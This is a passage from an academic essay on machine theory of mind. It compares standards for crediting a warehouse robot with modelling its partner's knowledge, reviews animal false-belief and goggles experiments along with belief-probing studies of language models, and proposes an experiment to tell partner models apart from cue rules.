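If agent A represents B's ignorance, for example with the two maps that Phillips and Norby described, it can still use that record when its task changes. If a programmer tells A to stop sending warnings and keep out of B's way, A already has the information it needs to predict where B will get stuck.

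It is hard to say, though, what makes a machine's internal state represent something. Suppose A stores the number 0.8. Its programmer calls this the probability that B is unaware of the pallet, but another engineer might call it the probability that a warning will be useful, and the program would run the same way under either label. Riemer and colleagues make a related point, that a model may rely on a variable that is perfectly correlated with what its partner is actually considering. The best way to choose between the labels is to look at how A uses the number. If A only multiplies it by the time a warning would save, either label fits. If A also uses it to predict B's route and interpret B's questions, the second label no longer fits.

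Riemer and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning agents without explicit models can behave the same way as agents with them. This is true in principle, but an agent without a record of B's ignorance would have to learn each new behaviour that depends on that ignorance separately.

### Computation

According to Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, researchers disagree about language models partly because they are asking different questions. Suppose people use a computation f to get from somebody's behaviour to that person's mental state, and a machine uses f′. Researchers can ask whether f and f′ give the same answers, or whether they are the same computation. When someone says that a machine "has" theory of mind, this can mean any of three things, each of which includes the one before:

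1. The machine gives the answers people give.
2. It also computes them in the way people do.
3. That computation works like a theory, in which a model of how mental states cause behaviour runs in reverse to infer the states.

Results that seem to conflict may be evidence about different claims. GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, which is evidence for the first claim. Several models correctly predicted that a person who reads "chocolate" on a closed bag of popcorn will expect chocolate. But they made the same prediction when the bag was transparent and the person could see the popcorn, which is evidence against the second claim.

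Hu and colleagues want researchers to study the computation behind behaviour. They compare a model whose makers keep correcting its mistakes to a lookup table for multiplication, to which someone adds each missing answer. The table gives more and more right answers but never learns to multiply. They also imagine a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. It would pass the mirror test, which psychologists use to check whether animals and children recognise their own reflection.

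But nobody knows what f is. Hu and colleagues list several proposals: people may invert a theory, simulate others with their own decision-making, or go straight from visible features to mental states. If people sometimes go straight from visible features, a robot that relied on cues might match them quite well. Failures are also hard to interpret, since people do worse with the transparent bag too. Hu and colleagues do not say which account is right, but they recommend checking whether success in one situation carries over to others that involve the same principle, and controlling for unrelated demands, such as knowing what "transparent" means.

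This answers the problem of evidence well, but it leaves a question about scope. A robot could track its partners' beliefs perfectly by a method no human uses. The second claim would then be false of the robot, which would matter much more to a psychologist who wanted a model of human thought than to a warehouse manager.

### The sceptical view

A sceptic can accept that A adapts to B and stores a number representing B's unawareness, but still deny that A attributes anything to B. Attributing ignorance to someone means believing something about them, which an agent without beliefs cannot do. Ward also describes theory of mind in terms of higher-order states, such as beliefs about beliefs, that an AI person would have in addition to mental states of its own. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists several reasons someone might deny that AI systems have beliefs,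 namely that they lack consciousness, free will, concepts, understanding, or minds altogether.

The argument is valid, but how convincing it is depends on what a belief is. The same work grants that AI systems, and even thermostats, clearly have goals and representations in some sense. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) distinguish undemanding mental states, such as knowledge, beliefs and desires, from demanding ones, such as conscious experience. They think people's ordinary practice gives some reason to ascribe the undemanding kind to language models, though further evidence could defeat that reason. They advise much more caution about consciousness.

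They also examine two ways of debunking such ascriptions. One is to show that an ability does not generalise, as when a student passes only their own tutor's arithmetic tests. But an agent can fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability. Language models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks rather than letter by letter, which is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. The other way is to explain where the behaviour came from. A sceptic could say that programmers gave A its estimate of B's unawareness, but that origin does not show that the estimate fails to represent B.

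A sceptic can reply that a thermostat does not really have a goal, and that using the word for robots changes the subject. If the missing ingredient is consciousness, no record of A's messages could show that A has it.

### Four misconceptions

Van der Meulen and colleagues approach theory of mind (which they abbreviate "ToM") from the perspective of people who build artificial agents. They identify four misconceptions among AI researchers, including themselves, and admit to exaggerating them for the sake of argument.

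1. "Humans Use a ToM Module, So AI Systems Should As Well". Studies of the brain suggest that human theory of mind comes from many processes that vary with the task. A machine may not need a component with that label, and its theory of mind could result from several social skills working together.
2. "Every Social Interaction Requires (Advanced) ToM". People mostly follow scripts and habits. Someone who hears "Could you open the window?" may get up without thinking, and only then wonder why a colleague who sits closer to it asked. Machines should likewise use scripts by default and reason about minds when they need to.
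3. "All ToM is the Same". People understand those who resemble them more easily, and children in different cultures learn to recognise knowledge and belief in different orders. The gap between people and machines is wider still, so designers should be open about what a system can do and build common ground with its users.
4. "Current Systems Already Have ToM". Language models pass many tests written for people, but it is an open question how well their scores predict their social abilities. They have done worse when they had to take part in a dialogue than when they judged it from outside. Researchers should test systems in real social settings.

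Van der Meulen and colleagues reject the idea that theory of mind is a single module and call it a behavioural phenomenon that various mechanisms can produce. That alone does not settle whether an agent needs to represent mental states. But they also say that a person who opens a door purely out of habit is not using theory of mind. These claims are consistent only if many mechanisms can count as theory of mind, provided they involve reasoning about mental states.

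The second point makes messages harder to interpret as evidence of a theory of mind. A robot built on this advice would send most of its warnings by habit and think about B only when something unusual happened, so its routine messages would look like those of a robot that could not think about B at all.

### The formal definition of 2026

In June 2026 Fabio Cuzzolin proposed a definition in mathematical terms, in *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind*. It treats theory of mind as a learning problem with two levels. An observer has to learn a mapping f that takes an agent and its environment and returns a model m of that agent:

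f : Agents × Environments → Models

m : Environments → Insights

Each model takes the environment as the observer perceives it and returns "insights" about the agent it models, such as its intention, its emotional state or its most likely next decision. For example, f might give A a model of B that, given a scene with a fallen pallet, returns a 0.5 probability that B is heading for the aisle and a 0.8 probability that B is unaware of the pallet.

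A second version of the definition separates the agent from its environment. The function f takes only a class of agents as input, which may be as broad as "delivery robots" or as narrow as B alone, and the environment enters only through m. The observer also revises f as it gains experience, so f depends on time.

The definition comes with eight principles. The observer should update its models continually, and start by simulating itself when it has no evidence about another agent. It should learn both by watching and by interacting, combine simulation with testing hypotheses, and look for new evidence when a case is ambiguous. It should also handle nested mental states, produce many kinds of insight and allow for uncertainty.

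The definition is precise about the form of a theory of mind but puts few limits on its content. Since an insight can be a prediction of behaviour, a program that learned to predict different robots' routes would seem to qualify, even if it never represented what any of them knew. Cuzzolin does not want to include such programs, and argues that route prediction differs from theory of mind because it cannot explain behaviour. The principles therefore have to exclude these programs, but they would also exclude a robot that knew exactly what its partners believed but never sought new evidence, because one of them requires seeking it.

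### Robot A under each standard

The table applies these standards to three agents. The announcer radios every blockage it sees. The estimator weighs the chance that B needs a warning, and the recursive estimator also considers what B thinks A knows.

| Standard | Announcer | Estimator | Recursive estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | No | Yes, if it draws on varied evidence | Yes |
| Function | Nearly, where messages take little effort | Yes, with partners that fit its estimates | Yes, with partners that interpret silence |
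| Representation | No | Yes, if it uses its estimates for more than sending | Yes |
| Human computation | No | Depends on how it estimates | Less likely |
| Scepticism | No | No | No |
| 2026 definition | No | Only if it learns its models | Only if it learns its models |

The announcer doesn't meet the interpretive standard. Treating it as a mindreader leads to false predictions, because it warns B about the pallet even when B has just driven past it, whereas assuming that it simply reports what it sees predicts its behavior perfectly. The estimator's silences make sense if it has views about what B knows, and they meet Bennett's condition if different kinds of evidence can produce them. The recursive estimator warns B after B has seen it leave the aisle, and an observer would struggle to predict that without supposing that A considers what B expects.

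Agents can meet the functional standard to different degrees. If half of A's partners need a warning and a needless one takes 5 seconds, the announcer's average regret is 2.5 seconds, compared with 27.5 seconds for a robot that never speaks. If messages took no time, the announcer's regret would be zero. The estimator does better than the announcer as long as its figures are accurate for the partner. It would keep warning a new robot that always checked the ceiling camera, unless it learned from that robot's behaviour. The recursive estimator has an advantage only with partners that interpret silence.

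The announcer stores nothing about B, so it fails the representational standard. The estimator keeps an estimate of B's unawareness separate from its own knowledge of the pallet, and it passes if it can use that estimate for something besides deciding whether to send a message. The recursive estimator already does this, because it has to use the estimate to predict that B will skip the camera check before it can decide whether to speak.

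Whether the estimator computes as people do depends on where its figures come from. It follows one leading account of human theory of mind if it infers B's beliefs and goals from B's movements by inverse planning, but not if it looks them up in a table that an engineer filled in. The recursive estimator is more sophisticated but less likely to match people, because it considers B's view of A before every message. Van der Meulen and colleagues report that people often don't apply theory of mind unless something prompts them, and that they sometimes struggle with second-order reasoning in complex games.

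The sceptic rejects all three robots, whatever their designs. The 2026 definition concerns the process of learning models of different agents. The announcer has no model of B, and the other two robots have a model but use fixed formulas instead of learning it. Even a version that learned would have to satisfy the eight principles, and only the recursive estimator handles nested mental states.

### Which disagreements are about facts

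One way to sort these disagreements is to imagine that everyone has agent A's complete program and a full record of its behaviour. In a warehouse where sending messages carries no penalty, everyone would agree that the announcer serves its partners perfectly and stores nothing about them. People who still disagreed about whether it had a theory of mind would be disagreeing about what the term means.

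Other disputes are about facts. Reading the program would settle whether the estimator uses its figure for B's unawareness in more than one way, and checking its record would settle whether it copes with unfamiliar partners. Whether it computes as people do is also a factual question, but we don't know enough about how people do it. With language models, even the first question is hard to answer, because nobody can read off what their internal numbers represent.

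The sceptic's position mixes a factual question about which systems are conscious with a choice about whether to use the word "attribute" only for conscious beings. The question presumably has an answer, though reading A's program may not be enough to find it.

Dennett's standard raises a further problem, because people disagree about what kind of question they are asking when they ask whether an agent has a belief. Dennett describes one view on which having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal matter that observers can only guess at, and an opposing view on which it is more like having style or talent. Someone who holds the first view will think a complete record of A's behaviour could omit the most important fact, while someone who holds the second may think there is nothing to find beyond that record.

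Research on animals has the same difficulty. Bermudez (2009) observed that claims about mindreading in animals often only seem to contradict each other, and that theorists who seem to agree may be talking about different things. He distinguished three versions of the hypothesis that animals read minds.

The bold claim that timely communication is itself a primitive theory of mind therefore means different things under different standards. Under the functional standard, it is nearly true by definition, as long as partners' needs vary and needless messages are penalized. Under the representational standard, it is a claim about A's memory, and good timing can support that claim but not establish it. The choice of standard can reasonably depend on what it is for. Riemer and colleagues regard functional success as a necessary test before people let an AI system act for itself, and a manager deciding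 whether A should direct traffic would have good reason to agree. Ward is concerned with whether an AI system could be a person, and low regret would not be enough to establish that.

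## Experiments that separate partner modelling from cue rules

Even if theory of mind requires representing a partner's mental states, we still have to find out whether a particular agent does so. Either a partner model or a cue rule could explain most of the behaviour described so far. The bonobos may have pointed because a barrier had no window, and robot A may send its warnings because a lamp is lit. A useful experiment needs a situation in which a partner model and a cue rule would produce different behaviour.

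### Why more controls do not help

In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argued that most experiments on animals cannot separate partner modelling from cue rules. They discussed a version of the food competition by Hare, Call and Tomasello with two dominant chimpanzees, Joe and Mary. Joe watches an experimenter hide some food, and then a low-ranking chimpanzee faces Mary, who did not watch. If it is bolder with Mary than with Joe, it may have worked out that she doesn't know where the food is. Or it may have noticed only that Joe was present and facing the food, and that chimpanzees in that position usually go and get it.

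Povinelli and Vonk accepted that chimpanzees form general categories of behaviour, such as "threat display", and use them to predict what will happen next, rather than merely learning links between single cues and responses. They objected that an animal must notice that a person was facing the food before it can attribute knowledge to him, and that once it has noticed this, it can predict what he will do without the attribution. A new control condition only replaces one observable cue with another, so "control will chase control with no end in sight".

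The philosopher Robert Lurz stated the problem generally in 2011, in a passage quoted in the lecture slides *The Behaviour Reading Demon*. An animal can attribute a mental state only from what it can observe. Every hypothesis that an animal reads minds therefore has "a complementary behavior-reading hypothesis", in which the animal makes the same prediction directly from the same observations. In the warehouse, A might reason that B was facing the pallet when it fell, so B knows about it, so B will go round it. Without the middle step, A would still have a rule that makes the same prediction.

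The rule is harder to write than it sounds. *The Behaviour Reading Demon* considers a version in which a dominant chimpanzee goes after food that it can reach and was facing when somebody placed it. This version fails when the experimenter moves the food after the dominant has stopped watching. The rule could refer to the food's current location instead, but it would still need exceptions for food that smells strongly or has a trail of grapes leading to it. Butterfill imagines a "behaviour reading demon" that has a suitable rule for every case. He argues that researchers can credit an animal with representing mental states without first ruling out such a demon, because the idea yields hardly any testable hypotheses.

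Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, goes further and argues that no single experiment could solve Lurz's problem. Mind readers infer mental states from observable cues, so a critic can always claim that the animal responds to the cues directly, without attributing a mental state. The philosopher Carl Hempel had pointed out that the same objection can be made to any scientific theory that mentions unobservable things. Scientists don't give up such theories for that reason, and Halina thinks psychologists shouldn't either.

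Halina's solution is to look at many experiments together. Chimpanzees treat a competitor or a human as unable to see something when that individual is facing away, has closed eyes or is behind an opaque barrier. These situations look quite different, but in all of them the individual can't see. Halina adds that the sceptics' rules "predict" results only after those results are published. She accepts that a single observable cue common to all the experiments would undermine the argument, and Lurz has proposed one, a direct line of gaze.

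This reply, like Bennett's argument about Sarah, makes the cue rules less plausible but does not rule them out. It is weaker for robots than for animals, because a chimpanzee is unlikely to have evolved a separate rule for every experiment, whereas a programmer with enough time could write fifty such rules for A.

*Snipping or Editing?* describes a test that the philosopher Elliott Sober suggested for the sceptics' position. In experiments by Melis and colleagues, chimpanzees stole food through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one, and through a quiet trapdoor rather than a noisy one. A chimpanzee could have learned a separate rule for each task, but there is no obvious reason why learning one rule should make it more likely to have learned the other. If the same animals tend to succeed at both tasks, an understanding of what the competitor can notice would explain it. General intelligence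 or a strong liking for the food would also explain it, so the comparison would need a third task unrelated to other minds.

### The goggles test

Heyes proposed an experiment in which the subject has no useful experience of how others behave. A chimpanzee would first wear two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. It can see through one pair but not the other, and the colours are swapped for half the animals. It never sees anyone else wearing them. It then learns, as in the earlier experiment with a Knower and a Guesser, to follow the trainer who was in the room when somebody hid food.

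In occasional test trials both trainers stay in the room, and each puts on a different pair of goggles while a third person hides the food. A chimpanzee that understands seeing should follow the trainer in the clear goggles. It gets a reward either on all of these trials or on none, so it cannot learn from the rewards which trainer to follow. Heyes would also try to train other chimpanzees to tell clear goggles from opaque ones with rims of the same colour. If they succeeded, the goggles would differ in some way other than rim colour that chimpanzees can detect.

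Povinelli and Vonk suggested using buckets instead of goggles, and stated two conditions for such a test. The cue must be arbitrary, such as the colour of a bucket's rim, and the subject must never have seen how others behave when the cue is present. An earlier experiment by Povinelli and colleagues did not meet the second condition. Chimpanzees could beg from a person with a bucket over her head or from one holding a bucket on her shoulder, and they showed no preference. Even a correct choice could have come from a learned rule, because the chimpanzees had already had plenty of chances to learn how people behave when something covers their faces.

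Results from such tests have been mixed. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) summarises the earlier ones. Meltzoff and Brooks gave some 18-month-old infants a trick blindfold that they could see through. These infants later followed a blindfolded adult's gaze more than infants who had worn an ordinary blindfold did. Karg and colleagues found that chimpanzees' own experience with masks made no difference to whether they followed a masked person's gaze. But when the chimpanzees could steal food, they preferred to take it from under a lid that the experimenter could not see through.

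Lonardo and colleagues tested 92 pet dogs. In the first of two experiments, 32 dogs explored a blue tunnel and a yellow one, one with a transparent screen inside and the other with an opaque one. Then the experimenter sat down out of sight and made chopping noises. The dogs could no longer see the screens, but 23 of the 32 went first to the tunnel that would let them watch her, so they had clearly learned which tunnel was which. Yet when she gazed into a tunnel towards a bucket at the far end, they were no more likely to look at the bucket if she could see it than if the opaque screen blocked her view. In the second experiment, dogs could steal forbidden treats, and they did not start with the one that the opaque screen hid from her.

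A separate check showed that the dogs remembered the screens, so poor memory does not explain this failure. They knew how each tunnel affected their own view but did not apply this to hers.

### Apes watching a mistaken man

Heyes's original goggles test concerns seeing and not seeing. Krupenye, Kano and others developed a false-belief test for apes and later combined it with the goggles test.

In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans short films while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. To keep the apes interested, the films featured a fight between a man and somebody in an ape costume. In one film the costumed character hid in one of two haystacks, and in the other he hid a stolen stone in one of two boxes. The character or the stone then moved to the second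 hiding place, either while the man watched or after the man had left, and then disappeared. The man came back and walked or reached towards the space between the two hiding places, so his movements didn't show which he would choose.

If the man had seen the move, he should expect to find what he wanted in the second place, and otherwise in the first. An ape could not succeed in both conditions by always looking at the first hiding place or always at the last. It also couldn't succeed by looking at the object's real location, because the object was no longer in either place.

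With the haystacks, 30 of 40 apes looked at one of the two places as the man approached, and 20 of those looked first at the place where he falsely believed the character was, which could easily be chance (p = 0.098). With the boxes, 17 of 22 did so (p = 0.016). Among the 29 apes that saw both films, the preference was clear (p = 0.001). An ape that regarded the man as merely ignorant would have had no reason to expect him to search in one place over the other. This is evidence against Call and Tomasello's 2008 view that apes probably do not understand false beliefs. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* reports supporting evidence from what apes did to help a person.

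Krupenye and colleagues conceded that their apes might have used the rule that people search for things where they last saw them. To rule this out, *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) added a barrier. Each of 47 apes saw a white cloth screen in real life, and an experimenter held objects and food behind it for about five minutes. For 24 apes the cloth was a mesh that they could see through from close up, and for the other 23 it was opaque, but the two screens looked the same from a distance.

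All the apes then watched the same film. The man saw the costumed character put an object in one box, and then hurried behind a white screen. The character moved the object to the other box, then took it out and left with it. The man came out and reached between the boxes for six seconds. He should still think the object was in the first box if the screen was opaque, but if it was see-through, he knew the object was gone.

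Kano and colleagues scored each ape by subtracting the time it looked at the second box from the time it looked at the first, then dividing by the total time it looked at either. An ape that looked at the first box for four seconds and the second for one would score (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. Apes that had experienced the opaque screen looked longer at the first box than chance would predict (p = 0.019), while the others showed no significant preference. The difference between the groups was also significant (p = 0.033).

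This result is impressive because both groups watched the same film. The apes had never seen anyone else use the screens, so they could not have learned how people behave behind them. Kano and colleagues also checked that both groups paid equal attention to the object's movements, which answered an objection Heyes had raised against a similar study of infants.

The evidence is still fairly limited. Seventeen apes looked at neither box, which left 30 for the comparison. Kano and colleagues report that 7 of 13 apes in the opaque group looked first at the box where the man should search, compared with 6 of 17 in the other group. This difference in first looks, the main measure in 2016, was not significant. The researchers also switched partway through from black screens, one of which frightened a chimpanzee, to white ones, and analysed only the trials with white screens.

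Researchers have also had trouble repeating the human experiments that inspired this method. Kano and colleagues report that researchers could generally reproduce the result when the person in the film saw the object move, but not when the person was absent. In some of the failed attempts, participants looked more at the object's last location, perhaps because their eyes stayed there. Kano and colleagues chose the version that had been harder to reproduce, and their result agrees with the one from 2016. But many of the same researchers ran both ape studies, and most of the apes in the second had taken part in the first, so an independent group still needs to repeat the work.

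A critic can also revise the rule. Kano and colleagues point out that the apes might have assumed that people search in the last place to which they had a clear line of sight, and learned from experience whether the screen blocked such lines. They argue that an ape would still have had to learn how the screen affected its own view and apply this to somebody else. That seems to be most of what A needs to judge whether B saw the pallet. This ability also comes close to registration, the record of where an agent last encountered an object, and Kano and colleagues agree that their test cannot distinguish registration from full belief.

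Lurz designed a different test to rule out an explanation based on line of gaze. According to a review in American Scientist, the test involves a dominant chimpanzee that always goes for yellow bananas in its direct line of gaze. One banana lies behind a red filter, so it won't look yellow to the dominant. A subordinate that understands this should take that banana, whereas one that follows a rule about lines of gaze should expect the dominant to go for it. Lurz doesn't claim that this would exclude every rule, and *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* argues that his approach faces a logical problem.

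### Versions for artificial agents

*Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) reviews 21 tasks from research on children and animals, including the goggles test, as candidates for a test suite for artificial agents. The software was unfinished and the paper reports no results from agents, but it describes in detail how to turn the chimpanzees' food competition into a grid game.

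In their version, a subordinate agent and a dominant one wait behind doors while food moves to a hiding place. A door can be open, closed and opaque, or closed and transparent. The transparent door is useful because it separates being behind a closed door from being unable to see, which usually go together. An agent following the rule "the food is safe if the dominant's door is closed" would go for food that the dominant had watched through the door. Another version has several lanes, each with a bucket of food, and presents nine conditions in random order so that no single simple strategy works in all of them.

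Michelson and colleagues also saw that a programmer can control what an agent has experienced, by training one agent in a world with translucent glass and another in a world without it, whereas nobody knows everything a thirty-year-old chimpanzee has seen. *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* uses a test of this kind, adapted for an artificial agent from an experiment by Senju and colleagues. In that experiment, 18-month-olds expected a blindfolded actor to act on a false belief only if the blindfolds they had worn themselves were opaque.

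Language models are harder to test this way because their training data contains many descriptions of people behind glass, and probably of the goggles test. An arbitrary restriction would work better. Suppose a coding agent with an account labelled "heron" discovers that it cannot open a certain log file, and it has never seen another account with this label. Later it works with a partner whose account is also labelled "heron", and the log contains an error that affects the partner's task. An agent that applies its own experience to the partner should pass on the error. If its own account had been able to open the file, it should leave the partner to read the log.

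### Changing the partner, the task and the network

Researchers can also use the goggles test together with other methods, some of which are possible only with machines.

One method is to introduce an unfamiliar partner that uses the same signals but perceives the world differently. A partner that used different signals would mainly test whether the two agents share a code, as the agents that could not understand copies of themselves showed. For example, a robot with its camera at the back would see a pallet fall behind it and miss one that fell in front. If A has seen where the camera is, it should warn this robot in exactly the cases where it would not warn B. A rule based on which way a robot faces would get every such case wrong. Training matters too, and Michelson and colleagues note that Rabinowitz and colleagues trained their observing network on many agents with randomly chosen preferences,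 so that it had to learn about each new agent from its recent behaviour.

A small change to a task can also reverse the right answer while leaving most of the scene the same. The transparent door does this, as does the transparent bag of popcorn that misled language models. Testing an agent on both the original and the changed task is more informative than a high average score. If 90% of partners need a warning, an agent that always sends one is right 90% of the time, but it fails one case in every pair.

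Researchers can look inside a neural network for a representation of the partner's mental state. They record the network's activity in many situations, then train a simple classifier to tell from the activity whether, say, B knows about the pallet. Labash and colleagues used this method to detect whether a dominant agent could see the food. But the classifier may detect a cue instead. If 90% of charging robots don't know about the pallet and 90% of the others do, a classifier that detects only charging will be right 90% of the time. Researchers should therefore test it on situations in which half of the charging robots know about the pallet, where detecting charging would be no better than guessing.

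Successful decoding shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can change the network's activity to what it would be if B's knowledge were different, and see whether A's behaviour changes accordingly. This is more precise than removing a whole partner model, which Wang and colleagues did with their cameras.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) combined decoding and alteration in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. They used short stories in which a character either notices a change or misses it. In one, a barista fills a jug with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Mistral-7B, one of the models they studied, has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of its 32 layers), which are units that combine information from different parts of a text. Simple classifiers could decode from the activity of such heads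 whether a statement about the milk was true and, separately, whether it matched what the barista believed.

They then shifted the activity of selected heads in the directions the classifiers had found. This substantially changed how well the models answered questions about the characters' beliefs, and also affected related tasks, such as predicting what a character would do. The models therefore used the information, or something closely tied to it. But the stories state outright whether the character noticed the change, so the directions might partly reflect that wording. The models were also reading about people, not working with a partner.

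### A test for the warehouse robots

An experiment could combine these methods to test whether A times its warnings by modelling B. It would use two cloth screens that look identical from A's usual position. Before each trial, A would drive up to each screen and find out whether its own camera can see through it. A would never see another robot behind a screen until the test.

B enters the building with no information about aisle three. It waits behind the first screen while the aisle is clear, then moves behind the second screen. The pallet falls, and B comes out and sets off for the loading dock. A watches all of this and has one chance to send a warning.

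A sees the same scene every time, and what B knows depends only on the cloth. If the second screen is see-through, B knows about the pallet whatever the first screen was like. If both are opaque, B knows nothing about the aisle. If the first is see-through and the second is opaque, B has seen a clear aisle but missed the pallet, so it falsely believes the aisle is still clear.

A has already learned B's habits in parts of the building without screens. When B knows an aisle is blocked, it goes around. When it has no information, it checks the ceiling camera, which takes 2 seconds. When it thinks an aisle is clear, it drives in, and a blockage then delays it by 60 seconds. Sending a message takes 5 seconds, so a warning is worthwhile only if B wrongly thinks a blocked aisle is clear. If B has no information, it can check the camera in less time than A needs to warn it.

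The table gives the predictions for four designs, the first of which is a control trial without screens. The cue rule is "warn B unless B was in the open and facing the pallet when it fell". The ignorance tracker works out from its own experience what B could see, but records only whether B knows about the pallet. The belief tracker also records what B believes when it doesn't know about the pallet.

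| Trial | B's view of the aisle | Best choice | Announcing agent | Cue rule | Ignorance tracker | Belief tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B watches in the open | Knows it is blocked | Silence | Warns | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Second screen see-through | Knows it is blocked | Silence | Warns | Warns | Silent | Silent |
| Both screens opaque | No information | Silence | Warns | Warns | Warns | Silent |
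| First see-through, second opaque | Thinks it is clear | Warning | Warns | Warns | Warns | Warns |
| Average time lost per trial | | | 5 s | 3.75 s | 2.5 s | 1.75 s |

The ignorance tracker cannot distinguish between the last two trials, so it warns B in both. If it treats them as equally likely, a warning saves (2 + 60) / 2 = 31 seconds on average and takes only 5 seconds to send. The belief tracker stays silent when B has no information, and loses only the 2 seconds B spends on the camera.

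All four designs warn B when it has a false belief, so researchers could not tell them apart from a trial of that kind alone. The time lost would help little, because the ignorance tracker and the belief tracker differ by less than a second per trial. Researchers would have to compare A's choices between trials. If messages took no time, even the belief tracker would warn B whenever B did not know, so its choices in those trials would match the ignorance tracker's.

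A might also stay silent because it has forgotten what the screens were like. Researchers could check this as Lonardo and colleagues did with the dogs, by giving A a reason to watch the aisle from behind a screen and seeing which screen it chose. They should also repeat the control trial after each kind of experience with the screens. If A sends more warnings after encountering an opaque screen, even when B is in the open, its messages don't depend on what B can see.

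Another set of trials could reverse the correct answer for an uninformed B. Suppose A learns that the ceiling camera has broken and that B drives in when it has neither information nor a camera. An uninformed B now needs a warning, so the belief tracker should switch from silence to a warning at once, although nothing about B or the screens has changed. The ignorance tracker would also be right here, but only because it warns an uninformed B whether or not the camera works.

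Robots have a practical advantage over apes in such an experiment. Researchers can copy A after its training, give each copy a different experience with the screens and test it once, so no copy can learn from the trials. Since the copies start out identical, any reliable difference in their warnings must come from that experience. But copies of one network count as a single subject, so to draw conclusions about a training method, researchers would have to train several networks from different random starting points.

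Lurz's problem would remain if the researchers recorded only warnings. A programmer could give A the rule "warn a robot that was behind a screen I could not see through", which would produce the ignorance tracker's column without representing what B knows. So in some trials the researchers should switch off A's radio and ask A to reach the far side of the building without getting in B's way. A should then expect B to take the detour if B knows about the pallet, stop to check the camera if B has no information, and drive into aisle three if B is mistaken. A rule that only triggers the radio would not help A predict B's route.

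If A succeeds, the researchers can look for an internal state that differs between copies of A according to whether B saw the pallet fall. They can then take a copy that found both screens see-through and set this state to its value in a copy that found only the second screen opaque. If the state is a partner model, A should now warn B and, with its radio off, predict that B will drive into the aisle. A's own knowledge should not change, so it should still avoid the pallet and still choose the second screen when it needs to watch the aisle. If it no longer treats that screen as see-through for its own camera, the researchers have altered its memory of the cloth rather than its model of B.
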